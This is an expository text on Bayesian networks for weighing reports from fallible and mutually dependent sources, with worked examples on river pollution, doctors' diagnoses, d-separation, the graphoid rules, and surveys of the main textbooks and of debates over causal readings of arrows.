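# Bayesian networks for reports, witnesses and the claims they support

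## How a Bayesian network states what depends on what

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a small table of probabilities for each variable. The arrows show which variables bear directly on which others, and the tables give how strongly. Together they fix the probability of every combination of values, so anyone who learns some of the values can work out how likely the others are. Computer scientists developed the method in the early 1980s for prediction and diagnosis in artificial intelligence, as Judea Pearl recounts in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models* (2009). Pearl was one of them, and he coined the name in 1985.

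Philosophers, psychologists, statisticians and lawyers have since applied these networks to the older problem of how far to believe a claim when several sources report on it. The sources may be witnesses, doctors, thermometers or newspapers. Few are perfectly reliable, and they may not be independent of one another. For example, two doctors may have read the same scan, or two newspapers may have copied the same agency story.

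In this example, H is the hypothesis that the river below a certain factory is polluted. An official announces that it is. The announcement is a separate variable, REP, which is "yes" or "no" depending on what the official says, whether or not it is true. What should someone who hears "yes" believe about H?

### From one report to two

The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability of A on the assumption that B is true. The usual definition is a ratio:

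P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Some conditional probabilities are much easier to judge than others. Pearl imagines hearing someone at the next gambling table call out "twelve" and wondering whether the game there is dice or roulette. The chance of a twelve is 1 in 36 with two dice and 1 in 38 on a roulette wheel, and anyone who knows the games can work that out. Hardly anyone could state directly the chance that the game is dice, given the call. Bayes' rule gets from the easy probabilities to the hard one. Its most convenient form uses odds, meaning the probability that H is true divided by the probability that it is false:

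P(H | e) / P(not H | e) = [P(e | H) / P(e | not H)] × [P(H) / P(not H)]

Here e is the evidence. The last bracket holds the prior odds, which are the odds a person gave the hypothesis before seeing the evidence. The bracket before it is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 3 triples them.

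Pearl's illustration is a burglar alarm that sounds in 95% of burglaries and, through false alarms, on 1% of other nights. Burglars visit a given house on one night in ten thousand. Multiplying the prior odds of about 0.0001 by the likelihood ratio of 95 gives odds of about 0.0095, or a probability of 0.94%. The alarm raises the probability almost a hundredfold, but a burglary is still unlikely. Because the update depends only on the likelihood ratio, an alarm that sounded in 9.5% of burglaries and on 0.1% of other nights would raise the odds by the same factor.

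Suppose a second official also says "yes". The ratio that matters is the probability of this second "yes" if the river is polluted *and the first official has said "yes"*, divided by its probability if the river is clean and the first official has said "yes". If the second official merely repeats the first, both probabilities are 1 and the second report adds no evidence. If the two officials' answers are connected only through the state of the river, the first report doesn't affect either probability, so the second report is as strong as it would be on its own.

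The technical name for that last condition is conditional independence. Two variables A and B are independent if P(A | B) = P(A), so that learning B does not change the probability of A. They are conditionally independent given C if

P(A | B, C) = P(A | C)

for all their values. Once a person knows C, learning B no longer changes the probability of A. When A and B are dependent to begin with and become independent given C, C "screens off" A from B. The phrase comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, whose best-known example, a travelling theatre troupe, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) works through with numbers. The leading man and the leading lady eat at the same restaurants. On one night in ten the food is tainted, and then each falls ill with probability 0.8. On other nights each falls ill with probability 0.1. Overall, each is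 ill on 17% of nights. If illness struck them independently, both would be ill on about 2.9% of nights, but the true figure is 7.3%. So hearing that the lady is ill raises the probability that the man is ill from 17% to about 43%. To someone who already knows that the food was tainted, the news about the lady is useless: the man's probability is 80% with it and 80% without it.

Two honest reports about a river each raise the probability of the other, because both depend on the state of the same river. They can still be independent given that state, and this conditional independence lets a listener multiply their likelihood ratios.

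### The graph, the tables and the product formula

A Bayesian network has two parts, a directed acyclic graph and a set of conditional probability tables. The graph has a node for each variable and arrows between some of the nodes, and no path along the arrows returns to its starting point. If an arrow runs from A to B, A is a parent of B and B is a child of A. A node's descendants are its children, their children, and so on. Each node with parents has a table of its probabilities for each combination of the parents' values, and a node without parents needs only a prior probability.

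Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, give a small example from science. A researcher tests a hypothesis (HYP) through one of its consequences (CON), using an instrument that may or may not be reliable (REL), and obtains a report (REP). Their working rule is to draw an arrow wherever one variable directly influences another:

```
HYP → CON → REP ← REL
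```

The hypothesis has no arrow to the report, because it affects the report only by making the consequence more or less likely.

This working rule helps in drawing the graph, but the Markov condition gives the arrows an exact meaning: each variable is independent of its non-descendants, given its parents. In the example, this implies three independence claims. HYP and REL are independent, so learning about the instrument alone does not change the probability of the hypothesis. Given HYP, CON is independent of REL. Given CON and REL, the report is independent of HYP, because the hypothesis affects the report only through the consequence.

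From the Markov condition follows the product formula, which gives the joint distribution (the probability of every full combination of values) as a product of table entries:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of X₁) × P(x₂ | parents of X₂) × … × P(xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Markov Condition* gives a short proof of the formula. The variables can be numbered so that parents always come before their children, because the graph has no cycles. Any joint probability can be written as P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) and so on, with each variable conditional on everything before it. The variables before a given one include all its parents and none of its descendants, so by the Markov condition we can drop all of them except the parents, which gives the formula.

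Bovens and Hartmann write h for the prior probability that the hypothesis is true, r for the prior probability that the instrument is reliable, p for the probability of the consequence if the hypothesis is true, and a for the probability that an unreliable instrument gives a positive report. The probability of a true hypothesis, a false consequence, an unreliable instrument and a positive report together is h × (1 − p) × (1 − r) × a. If h, r and a are each 1/2 and p is 3/4, this is 1/32. Any probability involving the four variables can be calculated from sums of such products.

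The formula is useful in practice because it needs so few numbers. Suppose ten officials each answer yes or no about the river. With H, that makes eleven yes/no variables and 2,048 possible combinations. Their probabilities must add up to 1, so a full description takes 2,047 numbers. If the ten reports are independent given H, the graph has an arrow from H to each report and no others. It needs one number for H and two for each report (the chance of a "yes" if the river is polluted, and if it is clean), which makes 21. With thirty officials, the network needs 61 numbers, while a full description needs more than two billion. According to Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, much of the scepticism about probability among AI researchers in the 1970s and 1980s came from this rapid growth in the number of probabilities, and the networks were the turning point.

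The saving in table entries comes entirely from the independence assumptions. Each arrow left out of a graph is a claim about the world, and if the claim is wrong, the network gives precise but wrong answers. If the second official listens to the first before speaking, the graph needs an arrow from REP1 to REP2. The table for REP2 then grows from two entries to four, and the total from 21 to 23. Adding these entries is easy, but it is hard to know that the arrow belongs there and what to put in the table.

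### Chains, forks and colliders

Any route through a graph, however long, consists of three kinds of junction.

In a chain, H → E → REP, each variable affects the next. The state of the river (H) affects a laboratory result (E), and an official who knows only that result makes an announcement (REP). The announcement is evidence about the river, but it adds nothing for someone who has read the laboratory result, because E screens off H from REP.

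In a fork, REP1 ← H → REP2, one variable affects two others. For example, two laboratories each take their own water sample from a river. If one finds pollution, the other is more likely to find it too. Once we know the true state of the river, the reports are independent, so a mistake by one laboratory doesn't change the probability of a mistake by the other. The actors and their dinner also form a fork.

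In a collider, H → REP ← REL, two arrows meet at one node. REL records whether the official is reliable. The state of the river and the official's reliability are independent until someone hears the report. Conditioning on the middle node makes the outer two dependent in a collider, whereas it makes them independent in a chain or a fork.

This last fact surprises many people at first, so here is an example that doesn't involve sources. Pearl describes a graduate school that admits students who have either high grades or special musical talent. The two may be unrelated in the general population, but they are negatively correlated among admitted students. An admitted student with poor grades is probably a gifted musician, since something must account for the admission. Statisticians call this pattern Berkson's paradox or selection bias. AI researchers call it "explaining away", because establishing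 one cause removes the need for the other as an explanation. Two causes of a report need not be related in this way, though. Given the report, the source being truthful and the claim being true each make the other more probable.

The chain H → E → REP, its reverse H ← E ← REP and the fork H ← E → REP all imply only that H and REP are independent given E, so no amount of data on these three variables alone could tell the graphs apart. A collider whose two parents have no arrow between them implies a different independence, which data can reveal. An arrow in a Bayesian network therefore need not mean causation. Pearl still advises drawing arrows from cause to effect, because people judge independence far more reliably when they can think about how one thing causes another. For example, it is easy to see that an announcement depends on the river only through the laboratory result, but the same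 graph would be hard to check if its arrows ran from announcements back to rivers.

### Reading independence off a graph

Larger graphs contain many routes between two variables, and the Markov condition does not directly state whether a given pair is independent given some third set. The d-separation rule does (the d stands for "directional"). A path between two variables is any sequence of arrows that links them, whichever way the arrows point. Let Z be the set of variables whose values someone knows. Z blocks a path if either of these holds:

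- the path has a chain or a fork whose middle node is in Z;
- the path has a collider, and neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in Z.

If Z blocks every path between X and Y, then Z d-separates X from Y, and X and Y are independent given Z whatever numbers the tables contain. If any path stays open, X and Y are dependent given Z for almost any numbers, except those that happen to cancel exactly. *d-Separation Without Tears* (2000), a short guide on the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, describes the same test as tracing a path with a finger, which must stop where two arrowheads meet unless that variable or one of its descendants has been observed.

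In this example graph, a laboratory tests the river once (E). Two officials, each with their own reliability, read the result and make statements (REP1 and REP2). A newspaper prints an article (NEWS) based only on the first official's statement.

```
        REL1
         ↓
      ↗ REP1 → NEWS
H → E
      ↘ REP2
         ↑
        REL2
```

When nothing has been observed, the first official's reliability is no guide to what the second official will say, as one would expect. The only path between REL1 and REP2 is REL1 → REP1 ← E → REP2, and the collider at REP1 blocks it because neither REP1 nor its descendant NEWS is in Z.

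Now suppose a reader sees the article, which states that the first official has confirmed the pollution. NEWS is a descendant of the collider REP1, so reading the article opens the path there, even though the reader never heard the official speak. The path is also open at E, the unobserved middle of a fork, so REL1 and REP2 are now dependent. If the reader then learns that the first official is trustworthy, they can infer that the laboratory result was probably positive, and so the second official will probably say "yes" as well.

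Once the reader also knows the laboratory result, E is in Z. Because E is the middle of a fork, this blocks the path again, so the first official's reliability is irrelevant to what the second will say.

Someone who has heard the first official can still learn about the river from the second, even though both report the same test. The path H → E → REP2 is open because this person has not observed its middle node, the test. The second statement helps rule out the possibility that the first official misreported the test. It stops being informative only for someone who has seen the test itself.

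One open path between two variables is enough to make them dependent, so finding one blocked path doesn't show that they are independent. Suppose both officials trained at the same institute, and the quality of that training, SR, affects how reliable each of them is. This adds the path REL1 ← SR → REL2 → REP2, which has no collider and is therefore open when nothing is observed. REL1 and REP2, which were independent before SR was added, are now dependent.

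### One source and one report

The smallest network for a fallible source has just the collider from above:

```
H → REP ← REL
```

Its structure is common to several models in philosophy and psychology, which Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compare. The version due to Bovens and Hartmann is the simplest. A reliable source tells the truth every time. An unreliable one says "yes" with probability a whatever the truth may be, and a bears the name randomisation parameter. The table for REP therefore gives these chances of a "yes":

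| | H true | H false |
|---|---|---|
| Source reliable | 1 | 0 |
| Source unreliable | a | a |

The table represents what a listener knows about a stranger, not how real witnesses choose their answers. A listener who has no idea how an unreliable stranger arrives at an answer can do little better than treat the answer as unconnected with the truth. Merdes and colleagues defend the model on roughly these grounds, but they also point out that it leaves out the systematic liar, whose every "yes" would be good evidence for "no". A rival model by the philosopher Erik Olsson allows for liars by spreading the listener's belief over a range of reliabilities, from always right through random to always wrong.

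Let the prior probability of H be 0.1, the prior probability r that the source is reliable 0.5, and a also 0.5. The source says "yes". There are four possible situations, and the product formula gives the probability of each together with the "yes":

| H | Source | Before the report | Chance of "yes" | Both together | After the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | reliable | 0.05 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.167 |
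| true | unreliable | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.083 |
| false | reliable | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| false | unreliable | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.750 |

The "both together" column adds up to 0.30, the overall probability of a "yes". Dividing each entry by 0.30 gives the last column. H is true in the first two rows, so its probability has risen to 0.25. The source is reliable in the first and third rows, so the probability that it is reliable has fallen from 0.5 to 0.17.

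The odds form gives the same answer for H more quickly. The chance of a "yes" is 0.75 if H is true and 0.25 if H is false, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 3 gives odds of 3 to 9, which is a probability of 0.25.

A "yes" lowers trust in the source here, even though it makes H more probable, because a reliable source says "yes" as often as the claim is true, which is one time in ten, while an unreliable one says it half the time. In general, a "yes" lowers trust when the prior probability of H is below a and raises it when the prior is above a. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2018), in *Partial source dependence and reliability revision*, quote a case from Bovens and Hartmann's later book with a prior of 0.3 and a at 0.9, in which a single positive report lowers reliability from 0.5 to 0.25. If the prior equals a, trust doesn't change despite the arrow from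 REL to REP, which is an example of the exact cancellation that the d-separation rule has to allow for. In the example above, a "no" lowers the probability of H from 0.1 to about 0.04 and raises trust in the source to 0.64, because the source has denied something unlikely.

The table of four situations also shows the effect of the collider. Before the report, learning whether the source is reliable would have left the probability of H at 0.1. After the "yes", learning that the source is reliable raises it to 1, and learning that the source is unreliable returns it to 0.1, because a random "yes" is no evidence. Learning about the river also changes the probability that the source is reliable. If independent tests later prove that the river is polluted, that probability rises from 0.17 to 0.67, and if they prove the river clean, it falls to zero. The two variables are now dependent because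 the report rules out one combination (a reliable source and a clean river) and halves the weight of two others. Here the true claim and the reliable source make each other more probable, whereas good grades and musical talent at the graduate school make each other less probable.

The assumption that H and REL are independent at the start can fail. Merdes and colleagues defend it with the example of an acquaintance who says that vaccines cause autism, since whether they do can hardly affect the acquaintance's character. But if H is the hypothesis that people in general suffer from confirmation bias, its truth would make any human source less reliable, so the graph would need an arrow from H to REL.

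For a single report, REL can be left out. In *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources*, Haenni and Hartmann (2005) compare the model with a reliability variable to a simpler one that has an arrow from H to REP and two numbers, the probability of a "yes" if H is true and the probability of a "yes" if H is false. If these are 0.75 and 0.25, the report again raises the probability of H from 0.1 to 0.25. The reliability variable helps in judging how far to trust the source next time, and it is necessary when one source reports twice or when the reliabilities of different sources depend on each other.

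### Three ways for sources to depend on each other

When two reports are independent given H, the only path between them runs through H. If there is another path, the sources are dependent even given H. Pilditch and colleagues consider a patient whom two doctors have diagnosed with the same disease, and distinguish three ways the diagnoses might be connected. The doctors may have used the same test results, had similar training, or talked to each other. All three can produce the same agreement, and a simple measure of correlation cannot distinguish them, but they require different graphs.

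If both doctors worked from one test, E, the dependence is shared evidence:

```
H → E → REP1
      ↘ REP2
```

The additional path is a fork at E, the test result. The two reports remain dependent even for someone who knows whether the patient has the disease, because a misleading test would mislead both doctors. Seeing the test result blocks the path, and after that neither diagnosis adds any information about the disease or the other diagnosis. The same is true of friends who have all heard the same weather forecast and, roughly, of jurors who sat through the same trial.

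If the doctors have separate evidence but the same possible reasons for error, the dependence is shared reliability:

```
  ↗ REP1 ← REL1 ↖
H                 SR
  ↘ REP2 ← REL2 ↙
```

SR stands for the common background, such as a medical school, and Madsen and colleagues use the same structure for economists from one good or bad department. The additional path runs from REP1 back through REL1 to SR and down again to REP2. The doctors may have learnt the same bad habit even if neither has seen anything the other saw. This patient's test results would not block that path, but information about the school or about how reliable either doctor is would. The connection is usually looser than with shared evidence, since two students of one bad teacher can turn out differently. In the extreme case, a single REL has arrows to both reports, and the two apparent sources are one instrument used twice.

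If the second doctor heard the first one's diagnosis before giving an opinion, the dependence is direct:

```
  ↗ REP1
H   ↓
  ↘ REP2
```

Here an arrow connects the two reports, and no further information can block a path of one arrow. The table for REP2 must list how likely the second doctor is to say "yes" for each combination of the true state and the first doctor's opinion, so someone has to judge how readily this doctor defers to a colleague. The first doctor's table doesn't include the second's opinion, which comes later, so a patient who hears only the first diagnosis can treat it as the opinion of a doctor working alone.

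## The textbooks and what each one teaches

Statisticians and philosophers worked out the rules of conditional independence several years before anyone connected them to graphs. Dawid (1979), in *Conditional Independence in Statistical Theory*, showed that much of the theory of statistical inference can be built on a few simple properties of conditional independence. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn arrived at almost the same list in *Stochastic Independence, Causal Independence, and Shieldability* (1980), because he needed the rules to define causal independence in terms of probability. Judea Pearl and Azaria Paz then noticed that paths in a graph obey similar rules, so *Graphoids* (Pearl and Paz, 1986) named the rules after graphs. Its subtitle gives the question the rules address: "When would x tell you more about y if you already know z?"

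### Four rules of irrelevance

Below, "X ⊥ Y given Z" means that X and Y are independent given Z. Each letter can stand for several variables at once.

| Rule | Statement | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | If X ⊥ Y given Z, then Y ⊥ X given Z | If Y is no guide to X, then X is no guide to Y |
| Decomposition | If X ⊥ (Y, W) given Z, then X ⊥ Y given Z | If two facts together are irrelevant to X, each is irrelevant alone |
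| Weak union | If X ⊥ (Y, W) given Z, then X ⊥ W given (Z, Y) | If two facts together are irrelevant to X, learning one cannot make the other relevant |
| Contraction | If X ⊥ Y given Z, and X ⊥ W given (Z, Y), then X ⊥ (Y, W) given Z | If Y is irrelevant, and W is irrelevant to someone who has learnt Y, then the two together are irrelevant |

Any relation that obeys symmetry, decomposition, weak union and contraction is a semi-graphoid. In *Conditional Independence and Its Representations*, Pearl, Geiger and Verma (1989) summarize weak union and contraction as the principle that learning an irrelevant fact does not change which other facts are relevant.

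The rules let us derive new independences from known ones. For the researcher's instrument, HYP → CON → REP ← REL, the Markov condition gave three independences. Bovens and Hartmann mention another that follows from them. Once we know whether the consequence holds, the report doesn't change the probability of the hypothesis, even if we don't know whether the instrument is reliable. The derivation uses all four rules.

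1. HYP ⊥ REL, and CON ⊥ REL given HYP. Symmetry and contraction turn these into REL ⊥ (HYP, CON).
2. Weak union gives REL ⊥ HYP given CON.
3. The Markov condition also gives REP ⊥ HYP given (CON, REL). Symmetry and contraction combine this with step 2 into HYP ⊥ (REL, REP) given CON.
4. Decomposition gives HYP ⊥ REP given CON.

The converse of decomposition fails, because a variable can be independent of y and of z separately but not of the two together. Spohn thinks this is why probabilistic independence feels so unintuitive. In ordinary speech, something that is independent of each is independent of both. Suppose the official announces that the river is polluted, and that the prior probability of pollution, the prior probability that the official is reliable and the randomisation parameter a are all 1/2. The announcement alone leaves the probability that the official is reliable at 1/2,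 and so does learning only that the river is polluted. Learning both raises it to 2/3, while learning that the official made the announcement about a clean river lowers it to zero.

A fifth rule, intersection, holds only when no combination of values has probability zero. If X ⊥ Y given (Z, W), and X ⊥ W given (Z, Y), then X ⊥ (Y, W) given Z. Suppose two newspapers print the same agency story about the river word for word. Once someone has read either paper, the other adds nothing about the river. Intersection would then imply that both papers together are irrelevant to the river, which is absurd. The rule does not apply because the papers can never disagree, so any combination in which they do has probability zero. A relation that obeys all five rules is a graphoid.

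Spohn conjectured in 1978 that the rules were complete, meaning that every general law of conditional independence follows from them. In *On the Properties of Conditional Independence*, Spohn recalls trying for half a year to find a proof. A referee, the philosopher Patrick Suppes, then judged the conjectures "almost surely incorrect" in a four-page report, and Spohn deleted them. Pearl and Paz made the same conjecture a few years later. Milan Studený refuted it at the end of the 1980s with a law that does not follow from the rules, and then proved that no finite list of such rules could be complete. In 2022 Cheuk Ting Li showed that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary list of independences implies another one.

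### What a graph guarantees

Bayesian networks avoid this trouble because the builder puts the variables in order and states that each one, given its parents, is independent of the other variables before it. The four rules are enough for a list of statements built this way, and d-separation finds every independence that follows from the list.

D-separation is sound, meaning that if Z d-separates X from Y in a graph, then X and Y are independent given Z in every distribution that satisfies the Markov condition for that graph. Thomas Verma proved this in 1986, and Verma and Pearl's *Causal Networks* (1988) gives a proof that uses only the four rules. That proof therefore also covers any other notion of irrelevance that obeys the rules, including some from database design that involve no probabilities.

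Completeness means that d-separation finds every independence the graph implies. If Z does not d-separate X from Y, then at least one distribution satisfies the Markov condition and makes X and Y dependent given Z. Geiger and Pearl proved this in *On the Logic of Causal Models* (1988) by constructing such a distribution for every case, so no other rule could correctly derive more independences from the arrows. For example, in the fork REP1 ← H → REP2, suppose H is a fair coin and both sources always report it correctly. The reports then always agree, so the graph alone does not imply that they are independent. *Causality and Semantic Separation* (2026) reaches the same match by defining a notion of separation that covers every possible choice of functions for the nodes and showing that it coincides exactly with d-separation.

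Completeness concerns all the distributions that fit a graph, so one particular set of tables may still contain independences beyond those the graph implies. If it contains none, the distribution is "faithful" to the graph. Geiger and Pearl showed that every graph has a faithful distribution, but their example used normally distributed variables. Meek, in *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks* (1995), extended the result to variables with a finite number of values. He also proved that almost all tables are faithful, meaning that numbers drawn at random from a smooth distribution have probability zero of being unfaithful.

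An independence beyond those the graph implies forces the table entries to satisfy a polynomial equation. In the network H → REP ← REL, a reliable source says "yes" with probability h, the prior probability of the hypothesis, and an unreliable one with probability a. The report is independent of reliability only if h − a = 0. On a square chart with axes h and a, these cases form the diagonal, which has no area. *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (2024) adds a topological version of this result, in which a small enough change to a faithful network leaves it faithful, and an arbitrarily small change can make an unfaithful one faithful.

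This reassurance is weaker than it sounds. Meek points out that the practical difficulty in learning a graph from data is near violations. If h is 0.50 and a is 0.52, a few hundred cases will look like independence. Also, people who model witnesses do not draw their tables at random. They choose round numbers and deliberately set entries equal, as in the row of the report table that gives an unreliable source the same chance a of a "yes" whether the claim is true or false.

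### The books

Pearl's *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988) brought these results together for AI researchers. It covers the rules of irrelevance, networks with and without arrows, updating beliefs by passing messages along a network, decisions, and rival approaches to uncertainty. Pearl defines a Bayesian network as a graph that shows no false independence but would show one if any arrow were removed. Spohn worked with the same independence rules and credits Pearl's group with the graph methods, which he admits in *Bayesian Nets Are All There Is To Causal Dependence* had never occurred to him.

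Pearl's later book, *Causality* (2000, second edition 2009), addresses a wider audience in statistics, philosophy and the social sciences. Its arrows stand for mechanisms by which one variable helps determine another, and its main subject is the effect of interventions. Hearing the official say "yes" raised the probability of pollution from 0.1 to 0.25, but if a campaigner forces the official to say "yes", the probability stays at 0.1. Pearl represents the forced announcement by deleting the arrows into REP, so that the report no longer depends on the river.

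Five other books cover the general theory:

- Richard Neapolitan's *Probabilistic Reasoning in Expert Systems* (1990) is for people who build diagnostic programs and want the proofs. Bovens and Hartmann send their readers there for the proof of the product formula. Neapolitan's *Learning Bayesian Networks* (2004) turns to the problem of finding networks in data.
- Steffen Lauritzen's *Graphical Models* (1996) is the mathematical statistician's reference. It treats graphs with arrows, without arrows and with both, for tables of counts and for normally distributed variables.
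- *Probabilistic Networks and Expert Systems* (1999), by Robert Cowell, Dawid, Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter, is the standard account of exact calculation.
- *Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2009), by Daphne Koller and Nir Friedman, is a graduate textbook in computer science. It has more than 1,200 pages and goes furthest on independences that hold only in special circumstances, the subject of a later part of this section.

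Work in Lauritzen's tradition uses a different test from d-separation, but the two always give the same answer. In the version Dawid and Mortera describe in *Graphical Models for Forensic Analysis*, you keep only the variables in the question and their ancestors, "marry" any two parents of the same child by drawing a line between them, and then drop all the arrowheads. If every path from X to Y then passes through Z, X and Y are independent given Z. In the earlier river graph, where a newspaper writes up the first official's statement, we can use this to test whether that official's reliability (REL1) is relevant to the second official's answer. If we have observed nothing, the statement is not an ancestor of either variable, so it drops out and leaves REL1 unconnected. If we have read the newspaper article, the statement stays because it is an ancestor of the article. Marrying the statement's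 parents then links REL1 to the laboratory result, which is connected to the second official's answer. This path represents the same "explaining away" dependence as before.

The standard book for philosophers is Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). It uses small networks like those in this section to study witnesses, instruments, the coherence of information, theory choice and voting, and requires little beyond basic probability.

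Three works are for readers who deal with evidence. David Schum's *The Evidential Foundations of Probabilistic Reasoning* (1994, paperback 2001) draws on law, intelligence analysis and history, and gives the most attention to what can go wrong between an event and a statement about it. Dawid and Mortera's model of testimony, based on the same line of work, splits a witness's reliability into three stages: whether the senses registered the event, whether the witness interpreted them correctly, and whether the witness reported that belief honestly. *Bayesian Networks and Probabilistic Inference in Forensic Science* (2006), by Franco Taroni and colleagues, is for forensic scientists. The second edition (2014), retitled *Bayesian Networks for Probabilistic Inference and Decision Analysis in Forensic Science*, adds how to use probabilities in making decisions. Norman Fenton and Martin Neil's *Risk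 Assessment and Decision Analysis with Bayesian Networks* (2012, second edition 2018) assumes the least mathematics. It teaches readers to build networks from "idioms", which are small recurring patterns, such as a true value and an instrument's accuracy with arrows into the observed value.

Fenton and Neil is probably the best place to start for someone building a network for a case with several witnesses, followed by Bovens and Hartmann for the arguments about what the numbers mean.

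### What an arrow means

These books use the same mathematics but give the arrows different meanings. Dawid's *What Is a Causal Graph?* (2024) classifies the books by Pearl (1988), Lauritzen, and Cowell and colleagues as probabilistic, and Pearl's *Causality* as causal. *Causal Inference* (2025), a survey, introduces the same graph three times, first as a drawing, then as a statement about probabilities, and then as a claim about causes.

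On the most cautious reading, the graph only lists independences, and an arrow marks a place where the graph claims none. Pearl and colleagues proved a result that supports this view: the builder can put the variables in any order and still get a correct Bayesian network. Suppose we start with the official's report, then add reliability, then the river. Reliability depends on the report, and the river depends on both, so this graph has three arrows, REP → REL, REP → H and REL → H, and needs seven numbers. It is correct even though the report does not cause the river's pollution. The usual graph has two arrows and needs six numbers. Both graphs describe the same probabilities, but only the usual one shows that the state of the river and the official's reliability are independent before we see the report.

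Dawid defends this reading most firmly. *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014) calls it "potentially dangerous" to treat an arrow as a direct cause, since nothing in the mathematics of the graph justifies it. *Beware of the DAG!* (2010; a DAG is a directed acyclic graph) criticizes researchers for drawing causal conclusions from independences in observed data with too little argument. Dawid's remedy is to give the intervention its own node in the graph. In the river example, a node F would have an arrow to REP and three settings: leave the official alone, force a "yes", or force a "no". F has no probabilities because somebody chooses its setting. The graph then makes explicit the assumption that the river does not depend on F, so anyone who doubts it can dispute it.

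Bovens and Hartmann take a middle position. They treat their rule of direct influence as "only of heuristic value" and take the graph's meaning from its independences. Most applied work does the same, including Fenton and Neil's, although some of Fenton and Neil's arrows plainly aren't causal. For example, one of their idioms defines a quantity from others, such as distance from speed and time.

In the causal reading, each arrow is a claim about the world. *Causation, Prediction, and Search* (1993), by Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, shaped this approach alongside Pearl's work. They leave "cause" undefined and assume that causal graphs satisfy the Markov condition. *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias* (Spirtes, Meek and Richardson, 1995) states that a causal graph has an arrow from A to B if and only if A is a direct cause of B, relative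 to the chosen variables, for some member of the population. When critics offer a causal graph that violates the Markov condition, Spirtes and colleagues reply that the graph satisfies it once the missing variables are added.

Spohn finds each of these replies convincing but asks why the strategy should always work, leaving quantum physics aside. If causation were entirely separate from probability, the strategy's success would be a remarkable coincidence. Spohn answers that causal dependences are nothing more than the arrows of a sufficiently refined Bayesian network whose arrows follow the order of time. Spohn admits that what counts as a cause then depends on the choice of variables and, if we avoid objective chances, on somebody's degrees of belief. Spirtes and colleagues find that unacceptable, and their view fits common sense. The dispute depends on whether we have a notion of cause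 that does not already rely on such networks.

The bookkeeping reading is enough for someone who only wants to know how far to believe a claim, but the causal reading is useful when somebody can change how the reports come about. For example, police who interview two witnesses separately remove the arrow from one statement to the other. To predict how this changes the second statement's value as evidence, they need to know that the arrow meant the first statement influenced the second, and that the other probability tables will stay the same.

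### Arrows that data cannot settle

If arrows represent causes, we would like to find them in data, but Spohn's invented example shows that a chain and a fork can fit the same data equally well. A ministry worries that 60% of children read Mickey Mouse comics. It suspects that authoritarian upbringing is a cause, because 70% of children raised that way read them, compared with 50% of the rest. A better study then finds that, whatever the upbringing, 90% of children read the comics if their parents were fans when young, and 45% if they were not.

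These figures imply that a third of parents were fans, and that five in six fans and one in three non-fans bring up their children strictly. These are the probabilities for a fork, upbringing ← parent a fan → child reads. The same figures also fit a chain, upbringing → parent a fan → child reads, in which half of all parents are strict, and five in nine strict parents and one in nine others were fans. For families in which the parent was a fan, the upbringing is strict and the child reads the comic, the fork gives a probability of 1/3 × 5/6 × 0.9 = 0.25, and the chain gives 1/2 × 5/9 × 0.9 = 0.25. The graphs also agree on the other seven combinations, so even a survey of a million families could not show which is right. The timing rules out the chain, because the parents read the comic as children, before they had children to bring up.

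Spohn's companion example has the same pattern of independence but leads to the opposite conclusion. Germans born between 1943 and 1953 were more likely than others to call the Rolling Stones the greatest band on earth, but among people enthusiastic about the latest album the share was about 80% whatever their age. Enthusiasm for the album comes after birth and before the judgement, so here the chain is the right structure, and date of birth influences the judgement indirectly.

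Dawid's 2014 paper uses a general test: two graphs imply the same independences exactly when they have the same skeleton (the same links, ignoring arrowheads) and the same "immoralities" (colliders whose two parents are not linked). In the graph H → E → REP ← REL, which represents a laboratory result and an official who reads it, the collider at REP fixes the direction of both arrows into it. Reversing the arrow between H and E neither creates nor removes an immorality, so data cannot determine its direction.

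This limits what anyone can learn from records of agreement. Suppose a hospital has the true condition and both doctors' diagnoses for thousands of patients, and the diagnoses remain dependent given the condition. If one doctor heard the other's opinion, all three variables are linked to one another, so the graph has no immoralities and the data cannot show which doctor spoke first. Independence tests on these records also cannot rule out that the doctors never spoke and both relied on an unrecorded test. The hospital would have to find out what each doctor saw and when.

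### What only the tables show

The graph doesn't show how strong a dependence is, or even whether it is positive or negative. The two-node graph H → REP fits an honest witness, a witness who is right 51% of the time and a witness who always lies.

The graph also omits some independences. Conditional independence given REL has to hold for every value of REL. In H → REP ← REL, a reliable source's report always matches the truth, so H and REP are dependent given REL, and d-separation correctly implies no independence. But when REL is "unreliable", the chance of a "yes" is *a* whether or not the river is polluted, so the report is independent of the truth. Only the table shows this, in its row of two equal entries. The usual name for this is context-specific independence, which Craig Boutilier, Friedman, Moisés Goldszmidt and Koller introduced in 1996.

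For testimony, the most important independence may be that a report (REP) does not depend on the hypothesis (H) when the source is unreliable. A lawyer can make a statement worthless by proving that the witness was guessing, or decisive by proving that the witness had a clear view. Either proof sets the value of the same node, but the arrows alone would suggest that the statement matters in both cases. One remedy is to draw two graphs, one for reliable sources with an arrow from H to REP and one for unreliable sources without it. Geiger showed that a collection of graphs can represent any distribution perfectly, but the number needed is exponential on average, so for most purposes people keep one graph and look for the independence in the probability table.

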